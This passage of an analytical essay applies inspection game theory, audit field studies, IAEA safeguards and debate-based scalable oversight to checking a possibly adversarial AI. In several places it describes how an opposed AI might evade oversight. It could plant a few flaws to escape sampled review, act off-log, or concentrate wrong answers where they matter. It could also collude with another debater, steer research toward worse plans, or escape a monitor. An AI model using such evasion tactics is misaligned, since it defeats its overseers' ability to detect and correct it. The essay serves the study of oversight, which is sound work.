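The opponent is no worse off under commitment, since its expected gain equals the right-hand column with or without it. Commitment eliminates the violations that the overseer would have caught, which would have harmed both sides, and the successful ones that the opponent would have risked while inspections remained. The opponent now violates only if the random schedule uses up every inspection before the last period, and the right-hand column is also the probability of that happening.

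The losses in the left-hand column don't depend on the penalty, b, because von Stengel's formula for the overseer's loss without commitment uses the overseer's own cost in place of b. A harsher penalty would make the opponent worse off but wouldn't change the overseer's loss, which is Tsebelis's paradox extended to several periods. With commitment, raising b from 1 to 19 would cut the loss with two inspections from 0.27 to less than 0.01. An overseer that wants penalties to reduce its losses therefore has to commit to its inspection rate in advance.

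These results assume that an inspection never accuses an innocent party. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) extends the idea to inspections that can raise false alarms and finds that announcing the procedure still leads to lawful behaviour under reasonable assumptions.

### Where commitment fails

The most obvious weakness of fixing the number of inspections is that they run out. The overseer could instead toss a slightly weighted coin in every period and inspect whenever it lands heads. With b = 1, the deterrence threshold 1/(1 + b) is one half, so inspecting with a probability just above that makes a violation unprofitable in every period, whatever has happened before. Over four periods, this takes about two inspections on average and brings the loss to zero, whereas exactly two inspections leave a loss of 0.27. However, the overseer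 must be prepared to inspect in all four periods, and will have to do so in about one run in sixteen. Von Stengel mentions an agreed overall frequency with a public random draw as a possible extension of his model.

An overseer can sustain a steady inspection rate only if the penalty is large enough. If it can inspect a tenth of all occasions, it needs a penalty factor above 9. If the penalty factor is smaller, the overseer does better to reduce the number of occasions on which a serious violation is possible. With b = 1, two inspections leave a loss of 0.27 over four periods, 0.14 over three, and no loss over two.

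Commitment also fails if the opponent doesn't believe it. A schedule that deters every violation never catches anybody, so the overseer is tempted to skip inspections, like a ticket inspector whose passengers all pay. An opponent that expects this will start violating again, so the overseer can't have full control of the schedule. For example, an outside body could hold the budget and randomly choose which occasions to inspect.

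The opponent must also be unable to predict the draw. If it knows which periods the overseer will inspect, it picks another period and gains the full 1. Inspecting at the right average rate doesn't prevent this, as Gemma 4 illustrated in Foster's experiment. If the opponent learns the whole schedule in advance even one time in ten, its expected gain against two inspections rises from 0.27 to about 0.35.

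When a single success is irreversible, a loss of 0.27 means that the opponent gets its violation through in 27 games out of 100 and no later inspection can undo it. The penalty factor b is also likely to be small in such a case, because the opponent has so much to gain. If success would put the opponent beyond punishment, it has every reason to treat b as close to zero, and the loss goes back towards 1 − m/n. Real protection then requires inspecting every dangerous occasion or removing the ones that aren't inspected.

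### Opponents that do their worst

Maschler's result relies on the opponent complying when it is indifferent. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) make the opposite assumption in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*. Their overseer is something like a benefits agency that pays people according to what they claim about themselves. It announces a probability of auditing each kind of claim, and the claimants then settle on whichever equilibrium is worst for the agency.

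In their simplest example, half of the claimants are entitled to 1 and half to 2. Those entitled to 1 can claim 2, but they pay a penalty of 4 if an audit exposes them. If the agency audits a share p of the higher claims, they get 2 − 4p on average by lying and 1 by being honest, so the two are equal when p is a quarter. At that share, everyone might lie, and the agency's payoff would be 0.25. If it audits slightly more, everyone is honest and its payoff is almost 1.875.

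This example therefore has no exactly optimal audit rate. The agency can always save a little by lowering its rate toward a quarter, but the rate must stay above a quarter. Das and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that gets as close to the best possible payoff as the agency likes, for any number of claim types. The lesson for an overseer is to stay slightly above the threshold, which takes very little extra auditing and removes any dependence on the opponent's goodwill.

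They also prove that a higher penalty or a cheaper audit can never hurt an agency that commits. If the penalty doubles, the agency can halve its audit rate without changing any claimant's incentives, and so spend less on audits. An agency that waits to see all the claims before setting its audit rates can guarantee itself no more than one that fixes them in advance. This holds when there are so many claimants that no single claim affects the totals, and when penalties rise no faster than payments in proportional terms.

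A fixed audit budget creates a different danger. With 1,000 claimants in the example above, an agency that can afford 250 audits or fewer can't announce any policy that rules out an equilibrium in which everyone claims the higher amount. The audits are then spread over 1,000 claims, so no liar faces more than a 25% chance of exposure. With a larger budget, the agency can design a policy that excludes this outcome. The paper's claimants are people, but a company running thousands of copies of one AI model could face the same problem. If the copies tend to make the same choice at the same time, an audit team that can handle occasional violations may be far too small to handle many at once.

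All of this assumes that an audit always reveals the truth. Das and colleagues leave unreliable audits as an open problem.

### Announced audits in Indonesia

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested what happens when an overseer announces its inspections and then carries them out. His experiment covered 608 villages on Java about to build a road with money from a national programme. A typical village received about $8,800, more than its usual annual budget. The government normally audited about 4% of such projects, but Olken randomly chose some subdistricts where every village in the study would face an audit. A member of his research team announced this at each village's planning meeting, after the programme awarded the money and before construction began. The auditors would read out their findings at an open village meeting.

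To measure theft, Olken needed to know what each road had really cost. Engineers dug samples out of the finished roads to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel they contained, while surveyors collected local prices and asked workers what they had earned. The team also built four short test roads to find out how much material is normally lost without theft. Olken counted the difference between the village's accounts and the engineers' estimate as missing spending.

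About 27.7% of the spending on roads was missing in villages with the usual 4% chance of an audit, compared with 19.2% in villages expecting one. The difference of 8.5 percentage points is not quite significant at the 5% level (p = 0.058), and it shrinks to 4.8 points when Olken compares only villages in the same district whose subdistricts had spent equally long in the programme. When he includes culverts, retaining walls and other additions to the roads, the reduction is about 9 points with or without that restriction, and it is statistically significant.

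To make the threat believable, Olken had auditors visit one village in each of the chosen subdistricts during construction, and every village then received a letter promising another audit at the end. The villages visited early showed no significantly larger reduction than the others, which suggests that the threat changed people's behaviour and that anything the auditors corrected on the spot contributed little.

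Nearly a fifth of the money was still missing when an audit was certain because punishment was much less likely than an audit. The auditors found fault with 90% of the projects, but mostly for matters such as missing receipts or improper tendering, which rarely prove theft. The prospect of punishment seems to have mattered, because the audits had their largest effect where the village head faced an election within two years. Olken estimates that missing spending would fall to about 6% in those villages.

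The auditors checked accounts and construction but not who got the jobs, and officials in the audited villages gave more of the work to relatives. This may have been a way to keep some of their profit, though Olken points out that relatives might also have been better or more reliable workers. If it was favouritism, counting only the missing money overstates what the audits achieved.

### Public lotteries in Brazil

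Every village in Olken's audit group knew the auditors were coming, so his experiment is weak evidence about random schedules. Brazil's federal government has used a random schedule since 2003. It draws municipalities in a public lottery, held alongside the national lottery, and sends 10 to 15 auditors to each for one or two weeks. They examine a random selection of federally funded projects, and their reports go online and to the authorities that can prosecute. By February 2015, the government had held 40 lotteries and carried out 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities.

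The lotteries drew some municipalities more than once, so Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, compared those facing their first audit with those that had been audited before. Since chance decided which municipalities had a past audit, any difference should be an effect of that audit. Corruption was about 8% lower in the previously audited municipalities, and the likelihood of later legal action, such as a police crackdown or a conviction, was 20% higher.

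Mayors could work out the odds in any one lottery, but they didn't know how many more the government would hold, so a past draw could still teach them something about their future risk. Avis and colleagues think that an audit made the risk seem more real. Where local media could report the audits, corruption also fell by 7.5% for each additional neighbouring municipality audited, which supports their explanation. Publishing the odds was evidently not enough to make everyone act on them.

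The effect also depended on what the mayors stood to lose. Avis and colleagues fitted a model to the data in which fear of legal consequences accounts for 72% of the reduction. They found no effect on mismanagement that fell short of corruption. The model also predicts that increasing the audit probability by a tenth would reduce corruption by 14.6% among first-term mayors and by 9.3% among second-term mayors, who can't run again.

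A smaller Brazilian trial comes closer to Maschler's proposal. Avis and colleagues report that in May 2009 the audit office told 120 municipalities it would draw 30 of them for an audit a year later. This raised their risk of being audited by about 20 percentage points. Zamboni and Litschig found that the share of local purchasing processes involving waste or corruption fell by about 20%. So a one-in-four chance of an audit, announced in advance and backed by a public record of past lotteries, changed what officials did before any auditor arrived.

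Avis and colleagues contrast the Brazilian lotteries with audits in Puerto Rico, where reports published shortly before an election reduced corruption, but the effect had faded by later rounds. Brazilian mayors could not predict when they would be audited. Puerto Rico's predictable timing may explain the difference, although the two programmes differed in other ways.

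## Finding violations in records that the opponent controls

In most of the games so far, an inspection reveals any violation it covers. In practice, overseers often start from records that the opponent wrote, such as accounts, inventories or activity logs. They compare these with a limited number of their own measurements and decide whether a mismatch is large enough to indicate a violation. This is a statistical hypothesis test in which the overseer assumes that the opponent has not falsified the records, and rejects that assumption only if it would make the measurements very unlikely. But the opponent can choose the falsification that the test is least likely to expose.

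Much of this theory comes from nuclear safeguards. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear plants to check that states aren't diverting material to weapons. Avenhaus and colleagues solve two versions of the problem. In data verification, the overseer compares reported figures with its own measurements. In material accountancy, it checks whether the figures for material entering, leaving and remaining add up.

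### Checking a sample

Suppose the records list N items, the opponent has falsified d of them, and the overseer checks n at random. If a check always exposes a falsified item, each one escapes with probability 1 − n/N, and all d escape with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^d. So the chance of finding at least one is about

1 − (1 − n/N)^d

The formula slightly understates the chance of detection because the overseer never checks the same item twice. Krieger and Burr examine the difference in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*. With 1,000 items, 100 checks and ten falsified items, the formula gives 65.1% and the exact answer is 65.3%.

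| Falsified items out of 1,000 | Chance that 100 checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 900 |
| 4 | 34% | 438 |
| 10 | 65% | 206 |
| 50 | Over 99% | 46 |

The IAEA (2022) rearranges the formula in its *Safeguards Glossary* to find how many items to check. It starts from roughly the amount of material from which it can't rule out someone making a bomb, which for plutonium is 8 kg. If each container holds 2 kg, the opponent has to empty four. The agency usually aims for a 20%, 50% or 90% chance of selecting at least one of those four. In a store of 1,000 containers, that means checking 55, 160 or 438.

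Sampling is more likely to catch an opponent that has to break the rules many times than one that needs to do so only once. If a company reviews a random tenth of the code changes an AI agent makes, an agent that plants flaws in fifty changes has about a 1 in 200 chance of escaping notice, while an agent that plants a single flaw has a 9 in 10 chance. Even the agent that plants many flaws does some damage before it is caught, because an average of nine flaws get through first.

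The overseer can do better if it knows which items could do the most harm. Suppose 60 of the 1,000 code changes affect critical systems. The company could review all 60 and use its other 40 reviews on a random sample of the rest. A flaw in a critical system would no longer be missed because the sample left it out, but the chance of finding at least one of ten minor flaws elsewhere would fall from 65% to 35%.

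As with inspection schedules, the opponent must be unable to predict the sample, so the overseer should collect the records before drawing it. The opponent then gains nothing by falsifying one item rather than a similar one, and its best way to keep falsified items out of the sample is to falsify as few as possible. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* models an operator who keeps the number low by emptying whole containers. If some containers hold more than others, the operator may need to empty fewer than the average suggests. If three containers held enough to supply 8 kg, the 438 checks would have an 82% chance of finding at least one emptied container, instead of 90%.

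### False alarms and missed violations

The opponent could instead take a little from many containers. The sample would then include some of them, but the overseer's instruments might not be precise enough to reveal the loss. The overseer must set an alarm threshold, the smallest mismatch it will treat as a sign of a violation. Raising the threshold means fewer honest records cause false alarms by chance, but more violations go undetected. The IAEA generally keeps the probability of a false alarm at about 1%.

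Suppose the operator takes 8 g from each of the 1,000 containers, 8 kg in total, leaving each container short by 0.4%. The overseer measures 100 containers with a typical error of 1%. If the overseer tests each one separately and sets the threshold so that the whole inspection has a 1% chance of a false alarm, it detects the theft about 4% of the time. If it instead tests the average shortfall across the sample, much of the random error cancels out, and the chance of detection rises to about 95%.

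*The effectiveness of sampling plans* examines this combination, adding a test of the whole group to the IAEA's usual item-by-item tests because the group test is better at detecting slight falsifications. But averaging doesn't reduce errors that all the measurements share. If the overseer's instrument always reads 0.4% too high, that error hides the theft completely, however many containers the overseer measures.

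An overseer therefore has to prepare for both strategies. *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards* (Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, 2021) describes how the agency calculates its chance of detection for cases ranging from a few items with large amounts missing to many items with small amounts missing. Inspectors can also take quick, rough measurements of most sampled items and precise measurements of a few.

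### Balancing the books

Material accountancy relies on the fact that material can't simply vanish. At the end of each period, the plant calculates

material unaccounted for = opening stock + material in − material out − closing stock

With perfect measurements and no losses, the answer would be zero. In a plant that extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel, the IAEA expects a measurement uncertainty of about 1%. If the plant handles 800 kg of plutonium a year, the typical error (one standard deviation) is 8 kg, which is also the amount that matters for a bomb. The table shows the effect of this error at different alarm thresholds, assuming that errors follow a bell curve.

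| Alarm if this much is missing | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of detecting an 8 kg loss | Chance of detecting a 24 kg loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.0 kg | 16% | 50% | 98% |
| 13.2 kg | 5% | 26% | 91% |
| 18.6 kg | 1% | 9% | 75% |

In a plant a tenth of the size, the uncertainty would be 0.8 kg, and the overseer would almost certainly detect an 8 kg loss at a false alarm rate of 1%. Much larger losses can go undetected in a large plant because the same percentage error amounts to more material.

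An operator that takes material can leave the records accurate and hope that the loss passes for measurement error. It can also falsify the records so that they balance, but the records then disagree with what is in the containers, and inspectors may discover the mismatch by measuring the contents. Inspectors can check for both strategies by recalculating the balance from their own measurements.

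How many false alarms an overseer must accept depends on the penalty. To deter violations when the penalty factor is 1, it has to catch half of all attempts. In the large plant, it would therefore need the 8 kg threshold and would raise a false alarm about one year in six. When the penalty factor is 9, it has to catch only a tenth of attempts, and the false alarm rate falls to just over 1% a year. These figures ignore the burden of false alarms on an honest operator, which would make deterrence harder. Avenhaus treats the false alarm rate as the overseer's strategic choice, which it can announce in advance, like an inspection rate.

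Without such an announcement, harsher penalties can make undetected violations more likely. Avenhaus and Zamir (1994), in *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy*, calculated equilibria for a case where any alarm is 80% as bad for the inspector as an undetected diversion. When the penalty factor rose from 0.4 to 2.8, the probability that the operator diverted material fell from 87% to 54%. But the inspector responded by raising fewer alarms, so the chance of missing a diversion rose from 14% to 70%. The probability of an undetected diversion therefore rose from 12% to 38%, and it was still 35% at a penalty factor of 6. As in Tsebelis's argument, the overseer's reaction offset the benefit of the penalty.

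### All at once or a little at a time

An overseer that balances the books every month can test each month separately or test only the total for the year. Suppose each month's balance has an independent uncertainty of 2 kg, the operator wants to take 8 kg, and the overseer accepts a 1% chance of a false alarm over the year.

| | Overseer tests each month | Overseer tests the year's total |
|---|---|---|
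| Operator takes 8 kg in one month | 80% chance of detection | 12% chance of detection |
| Operator takes the same amount every month | 3% chance of detection | 12% chance of detection |

Monthly tests are much better than a test of the total at detecting a sudden theft, but an operator who expects them will spread the theft out. A test of the total has the same chance of detecting the theft however the operator divides it between months. If the operator spreads it evenly, no other test with the same false alarm rate does better.

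Avenhaus and Zamir state this result more generally. The operator does best by taking more in periods when measurements are less certain, or equal amounts when all periods are equally uncertain. The inspector's best test uses only the overall balance and ignores the stock measurements in between. The operator doesn't need to randomise, because knowing the plan doesn't help the inspector.

The result depends on the overseer not caring when it detects the theft. But the IAEA estimates that a state could turn pure plutonium compounds into bomb components in one to three weeks, so an alarm at the end of the year could come far too late. The agency therefore also checks stocks during the year, mainly to catch sudden thefts. In a two-period version of their model, Avenhaus and Zamir penalized the inspector more for early thefts, which led it to raise alarms more readily in the first period. With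 a penalty factor of 2, the operator responded by taking as little as 32% of the material in that period instead of half.

### What the records leave out

All of these tests start from what the opponent reported. If the opponent left an item off the list, the overseer could check every listed item and still not find it. The IAEA distinguishes between the correctness of a state's declaration and its completeness, and it began seriously examining completeness after discovering undeclared nuclear activities in the 1990s. An AI developer has the same problem if it reviews every action in an agent's log but the agent can act without being logged.

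More precise instruments help the overseer detect losses of declared material. In the 800 kg plant, with a false alarm rate of 1%, halving the measurement uncertainty would raise the chance of detecting an 8 kg loss from 9% to 37%, and halving the uncertainty again would raise the chance to 95%. But when the overseer is looking for undeclared activity, new technology can also help the opponent by making a secret programme smaller and easier to run.

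Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, model this as a race between concealment and detection. They argue that concealment has an advantage because companies improve general-purpose AI for commercial reasons, and would-be proliferators can use the results. Detection tools need public money and official approval, so they tend to improve in jumps after a crisis. In the model, detection starts well ahead, and the gap between the two determines how likely a secret weapons programme is to go undetected. The table gives the expected number of undetected attempts over ten years.

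| Initial doubling time of concealment technology | Detection improves as in the past | Large early investment in detection | As in the past, but weak detection invites attempts | Large investment, but weak detection invites attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| 25 months | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| 7 months | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.44 | 0.90 |

The model assumes a baseline of 0.5 attempts per decade, so a figure of 0.40 means that about four in five go undetected. In the fastest scenario, the figure rises to 1.44 when states respond to weak detection by making more attempts. Most of the harm in that case therefore comes from the loss of deterrence. Investment in detection prevents more than a third of that harm, though it barely helps when the number of attempts is fixed.

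Allison and Herzog present the model as a way to explore the problem, not as a forecast, and its assumptions largely determine whether concealment or detection wins. Concealment can rise from 20 to almost 120 on their scale, while even the large investment raises detection only from 50 to 82, so concealment must overtake detection if it grows fast enough. A model that let detection improve as far and as quickly as concealment could reach the opposite conclusion.

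The starting point is also uncertain. They calibrate the chance of discovering secret uranium enrichment using the IAEA's 90% target for detecting diversions of nuclear material, but a high chance of finding a gap in declared stocks is only weak evidence of a high chance of finding an undeclared plant. They support their estimate of how often states try partly by counting the secret programmes discovered since 1991, which leaves out any that nobody has found.

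## Whether a weaker overseer can check a more capable opponent

The checks described so far compare an opponent's records with measurements that the overseer can read. But an AI system may produce a proof, a program or a research plan that its overseer can't fully understand. Theoretical computer science shows that a weaker overseer can sometimes still catch a bad result from a more capable system. The strongest argument for calling oversight pointless, that such a system could make a bad result look good however often anyone reviewed it, is therefore false as a general rule, although it may still hold for particular tasks.

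### Questioning a prover nobody trusts

In an interactive proof, a checker with limited computing power questions a prover that has unlimited power and may be lying. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985. The checker catches lies by asking random questions that only a truthful prover can answer reliably.

The standard example uses graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the points of one turns it into the other. A hexagon and a pair of separate triangles both have six points and six lines, but no renaming turns one into the other. There are only 720 renamings to try with six points, but more than 10³² with thirty.

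Suppose the prover claims that two large graphs are not isomorphic. The checker secretly tosses a coin to choose one of them, shuffles the names of its points, and asks the prover which graph was chosen. If the claim is true, the prover can always tell, because the shuffled graph matches only one of the originals. If the claim is false, the shuffled graph could equally have come from either, so the prover can only guess. A false claim therefore passes one round with probability one half, and twenty rounds with probability of about one in a million.

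More intelligence doesn't help the lying prover, because the shuffled graph contains no information about the coin toss. But the result of the toss must stay secret, because a prover that saw it would pass every round, like an opponent that knows the inspection schedule.

In 1990, Adi Shamir proved that this kind of questioning lets a checker with a practical amount of computing time verify exactly those answers that a computer could find with a practical amount of memory, even if finding them would take longer than the age of the universe. "Practical" here means that the amount grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The theorem, written IP = PSPACE, covers questions such as who wins a given position in Go under perfect play, if the rules limit the number of moves.

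Shamir's method turns the claim into a statement about polynomials, expressions such as 3x² + x. Two different polynomials of degree ten or less agree at no more than ten values of x. If the checker picks x at random from a million values, a false claim has at least a 99.999% chance of leading to another false claim. The prover must then defend the new claim in the same way, until a claim is simple enough for the checker to verify by calculation.

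A more capable system can't always deceive a weaker checker. The checker is protected however powerful the prover is, but the method is useful only if a truthful prover is powerful enough to answer the checker's questions. The claim must also be mathematically exact, which rules out claims such as "this research plan is sound."

### Setting two AI systems against each other

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed extending the idea to ordinary language. Two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information, and one side's win is the other's loss. For example, one system, Alice, might recommend a holiday in Alaska while the other, Bob, recommends Bali. Alice could object that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob could reply that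 the express service takes only two weeks. The judge has to assess only the point on which the debate ends, not everything about the two places. The proposal depends on the hypothesis that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

A short debate can settle a long calculation, such as counting the primes below a million. Suppose Alice claims there are 78,500, when there are really 78,498. She must say how many lie in each half of the range. Her two figures have to add up to 78,500, so at least one is false, and Bob points to a false one. Alice then divides that half in the same way. After about twenty rounds a single number remains, and the judge only has to test whether it is prime. With debaters of unlimited computing power, such debates can settle the same class of questions as Shamir's method.

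The checker in an interactive proof can expose a lie through its own random choices, but the judge in a debate relies on the opposing debater to expose it. Training rewards each debater for beating the other, but two systems that both oppose the overseer might prefer to deceive the judge together. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this risk in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*.

Irving and colleagues tried a simple version of debate in which the judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. Two players that could see the whole image argued for different digits by taking turns to reveal pixels, which they could not falsify. With six pixels, the judge was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random and 88.9% of the time after a debate. Accuracy after a debate fell to 74.4% if the liar didn't have to name its digit in advance,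 so part of the benefit came from making the liar commit to one digit.

Human judges may be less reliable than the classifier, because people tend to accept arguments for what they already believe. Irving and colleagues raised this concern. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) studies it using AI-written debates that separate an argument's style from its facts.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

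In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges, mostly on physics questions, and fixed several weaknesses. For example, dishonest debaters would make a vague statement and later claim to have meant whatever suited them. The new rules let the other side question a saved copy of the debater that didn't know how the debate had gone.

They found no fix for what they call obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments for a false conclusion in which both debaters know there must be a mistake but neither can find it. Their example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number designed to be extremely hard to factor. A quick test shows the number isn't prime, so both debaters know it has smaller factors. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. At least one of those claims is false, but the honest debater could reliably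 say which only if they could factor the number.

The dishonest debater can also claim that a correct argument must contain a mistake somewhere. Whether or not the argument is flawed, the judge sees a long series of steps, nearly all of which look right on inspection. Random checks would probably miss a single wrong step, as they would a single falsified record.

The theorem about debate doesn't cover this case because it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who would find the mistake. Real debaters can't, and the dishonest one doesn't have to be more capable than the honest one, so an overseer can't solve the problem just by finding an honest AI as capable as the opponent.

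Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can support an argument only if it is short enough to search for mistakes or robust enough to survive a few. They believe many important decisions rest on arguments that are neither. Experts often know an answer from long experience and couldn't break it down into steps a layperson could verify.

They don't think the RSA example itself would defeat a debate, since an honest debater could explain to the judge why finding factors is so hard. They worry more about the physics arguments, because they couldn't find a feature that distinguished the dishonest ones from the honest ones.

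### Betting on where the mistake is

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes debates that an honest side can win with a feasible amount of computing, even against an opponent that uses vastly more. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that a human could judge. For a large program, that would mean explaining how and why every part works.

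*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the debate short by giving the two sides different jobs. The prover breaks its claim into subclaims, and the estimator estimates the probability that each is true. The prover then chooses a subclaim to pursue and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. It gains if it is right about the direction and loses if it is wrong, in proportion to the size of the estimator's error. This continues until the debate reaches something a human can judge.

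Suppose a false claim rests on ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither the prover nor the estimator knows which. The estimator can give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and still reject the claim, because it can also say that exactly one subclaim is false. Whichever subclaim the prover pursues is probably true, in which case the estimator's probability was only 10 percentage points too low. If the prover hides the mistake again at the next level, the error shrinks to about 1 point. The prover can gain very little this way, because to gain more it would have to know where the mistake is.

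The estimator can therefore counter a dishonest prover without needing much more computing power than the prover has, as long as each step has few subclaims. The bound on the estimator's work grows about eightfold with each extra subclaim, so ten subclaims multiply it by more than a billion. An honest prover also has to know the right answer to every subclaim it uses, and the human judgement at the end has to be correct.

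The most restrictive assumption is stability, which means small doubts about the subclaims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. An argument has stability ρ if an error probability of at most ε in each subclaim guarantees an error probability of at most ρε in the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies support. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion instead depends on ten subclaims all being true, ρ is 10, because a 10% chance of error in each could make it certain that one is wrong.

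If the prover can't find a stable argument, the method rejects its claim, even if the claim is true. The overseer then loses some useful work but is not deceived. Stability also affects how clearly the method rewards honesty. The method guarantees an honest prover a reward of 1/ρ^(d+1) for an argument with d levels. With three levels, that is 1/256 when ρ is 4 and 1/10,000 when ρ is 10.

A strategically opposed system could also exploit the fact that the guarantee holds only on average. Under the assumptions, training that reaches equilibrium produces a prover that answers almost all questions correctly. But the theorem doesn't restrict which questions the prover gets wrong, and an opponent would save its wrong answers for the questions where they mattered most.

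### Measured success against stronger models

Engels and colleagues measured how overseers fare against more capable opponents by having language models play each other in four games. They gave each model two Elo scores per game, one as an overseer and one as an opponent. In Elo, the rating system used in chess, a 400-point advantage means odds of ten to one. The researchers then compared these scores with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers.

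They then estimated what would happen with nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted checker of the next. Every step has to succeed, so four steps with a 90% chance each would all succeed 66% of the time. The table gives their estimates for a total gap of 400 points in general rating, with the best number of steps for each game.

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
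|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must identify a hidden killer by discussion and voting | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge must decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An auditor must spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor must stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% |

Debate looks best, but a judge who guessed at random would be right 50% of the time. If its errors fall evenly on both sides, a judge who is right 51.7% of the time condemns bad conduct only 3.4 percentage points more often than good conduct. By the formula that Agarwal and colleagues give for unreliable verdicts, even if this judge reviewed every case, it would deter an opponent only if the penalty factor were above 28. For an auditor that caught one attempt in ten and made no false accusations, the threshold would be 9.

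Repeating a weak check may not help much either. The graph checker's confidence grows with every round because each coin toss is independent of the last. But an auditor that misses a flaw because it doesn't understand the technique behind it could give the same wrong answer every time it is asked.

The results from the games are more encouraging than the estimates. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, greater general ability improved a model's performance more as an overseer than as an opponent. In Backdoor Code, it helped attackers more than auditors, but even the strongest attackers barely exceeded a 50% success rate against the weakest auditors, so the 10% estimate seems to depend on extending the trend beyond the games played. More capable attackers did better only because more of their backdoors worked, and their working backdoors were no harder to spot than those of weaker attackers.

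That last finding contradicts the idea that more capable models are automatically better at deception, at least for these models. They included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. The researchers had also told the models to play a role, and most of the backdoors would have been obvious to a human programmer. The study is better evidence that the balance between overseer and opponent varies by task than evidence of where that balance is now.

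### Where checking is easier than doing

Checking has its greatest advantage in formal mathematics. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes the announcement of an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, so nobody has to trust the AI or follow its reasoning to know whether the proof is valid. People only have to check that the formal statement correctly expresses the hypothesis.

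Proofs written for human readers are less secure. The first version of the prover-estimator paper contained an error in its main theorem, which three of its current authors found and corrected. Formal checking can also cover software, but only if the overseer can state exactly what a program must and must not do. A proof that a program meets its specification does not protect against harm that the specification leaves out.

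Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of misconduct, including deception and flattery. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Benchmarks measured how well each method worked, so no one had to judge whether the agents' ideas sounded good.

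An opposed agent might raise a benchmark score without fixing the underlying fault. Chen and colleagues therefore also tested the best methods on a benchmark that the agents had not optimised for, in longer conversations and on larger models. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) argues that developers can delegate such tasks even to AIs they don't trust, because anyone can read the result. People would still have to decide which numbers are worth improving, and whether a safety technique will keep working on more capable models.

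Those decisions are much harder to check. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can tell good proposals for safety research from bad ones. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and about which the researchers were highly confident.

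The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the experts in 60% of pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher. Guessing would give 50%, and the margin of error was about 10 points either way. Fable 5 reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, so it must have done worse than chance on the 18 where both proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models give too much weight to how well such proposals fit the question.

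Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents, but they scored near chance on this one. But the test may understate what both people and models can do. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that Fable 5 wrote very little before answering and couldn't search the web.

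Other recent work suggests that the difficulty lies in particular parts of research. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with what research communities went on to publish. The models were better at finding the right directions than at turning them into concrete approaches. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI rated the AI proposals weakest on their chances of success.

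Both studies concern the ability to produce good research plans, but an overseer also needs to recognise a bad one. Human experts often disagree about which proposals are better. In the TASTE study, the researchers' estimated agreement was only 53% before they discussed the proposals, and the 77% figure applies to pairs selected because the experts' preferences were strong. Many proposals therefore have no reliable verdict to test an AI judge against. If an opposed AI steered research towards slightly worse plans, its overseers would struggle to tell whether it was working against them or just had different taste.

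## Nuclear inspectors in states that hid weapons programmes

Seven states have pursued nuclear weapons after promising, under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, not to acquire them: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, South Korea, Syria and Yugoslavia (Baker, 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*). These states had scientists, intelligence services and years to study their inspectors, so their cases show how oversight performs against an opponent that plans around it.

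### How safeguards work

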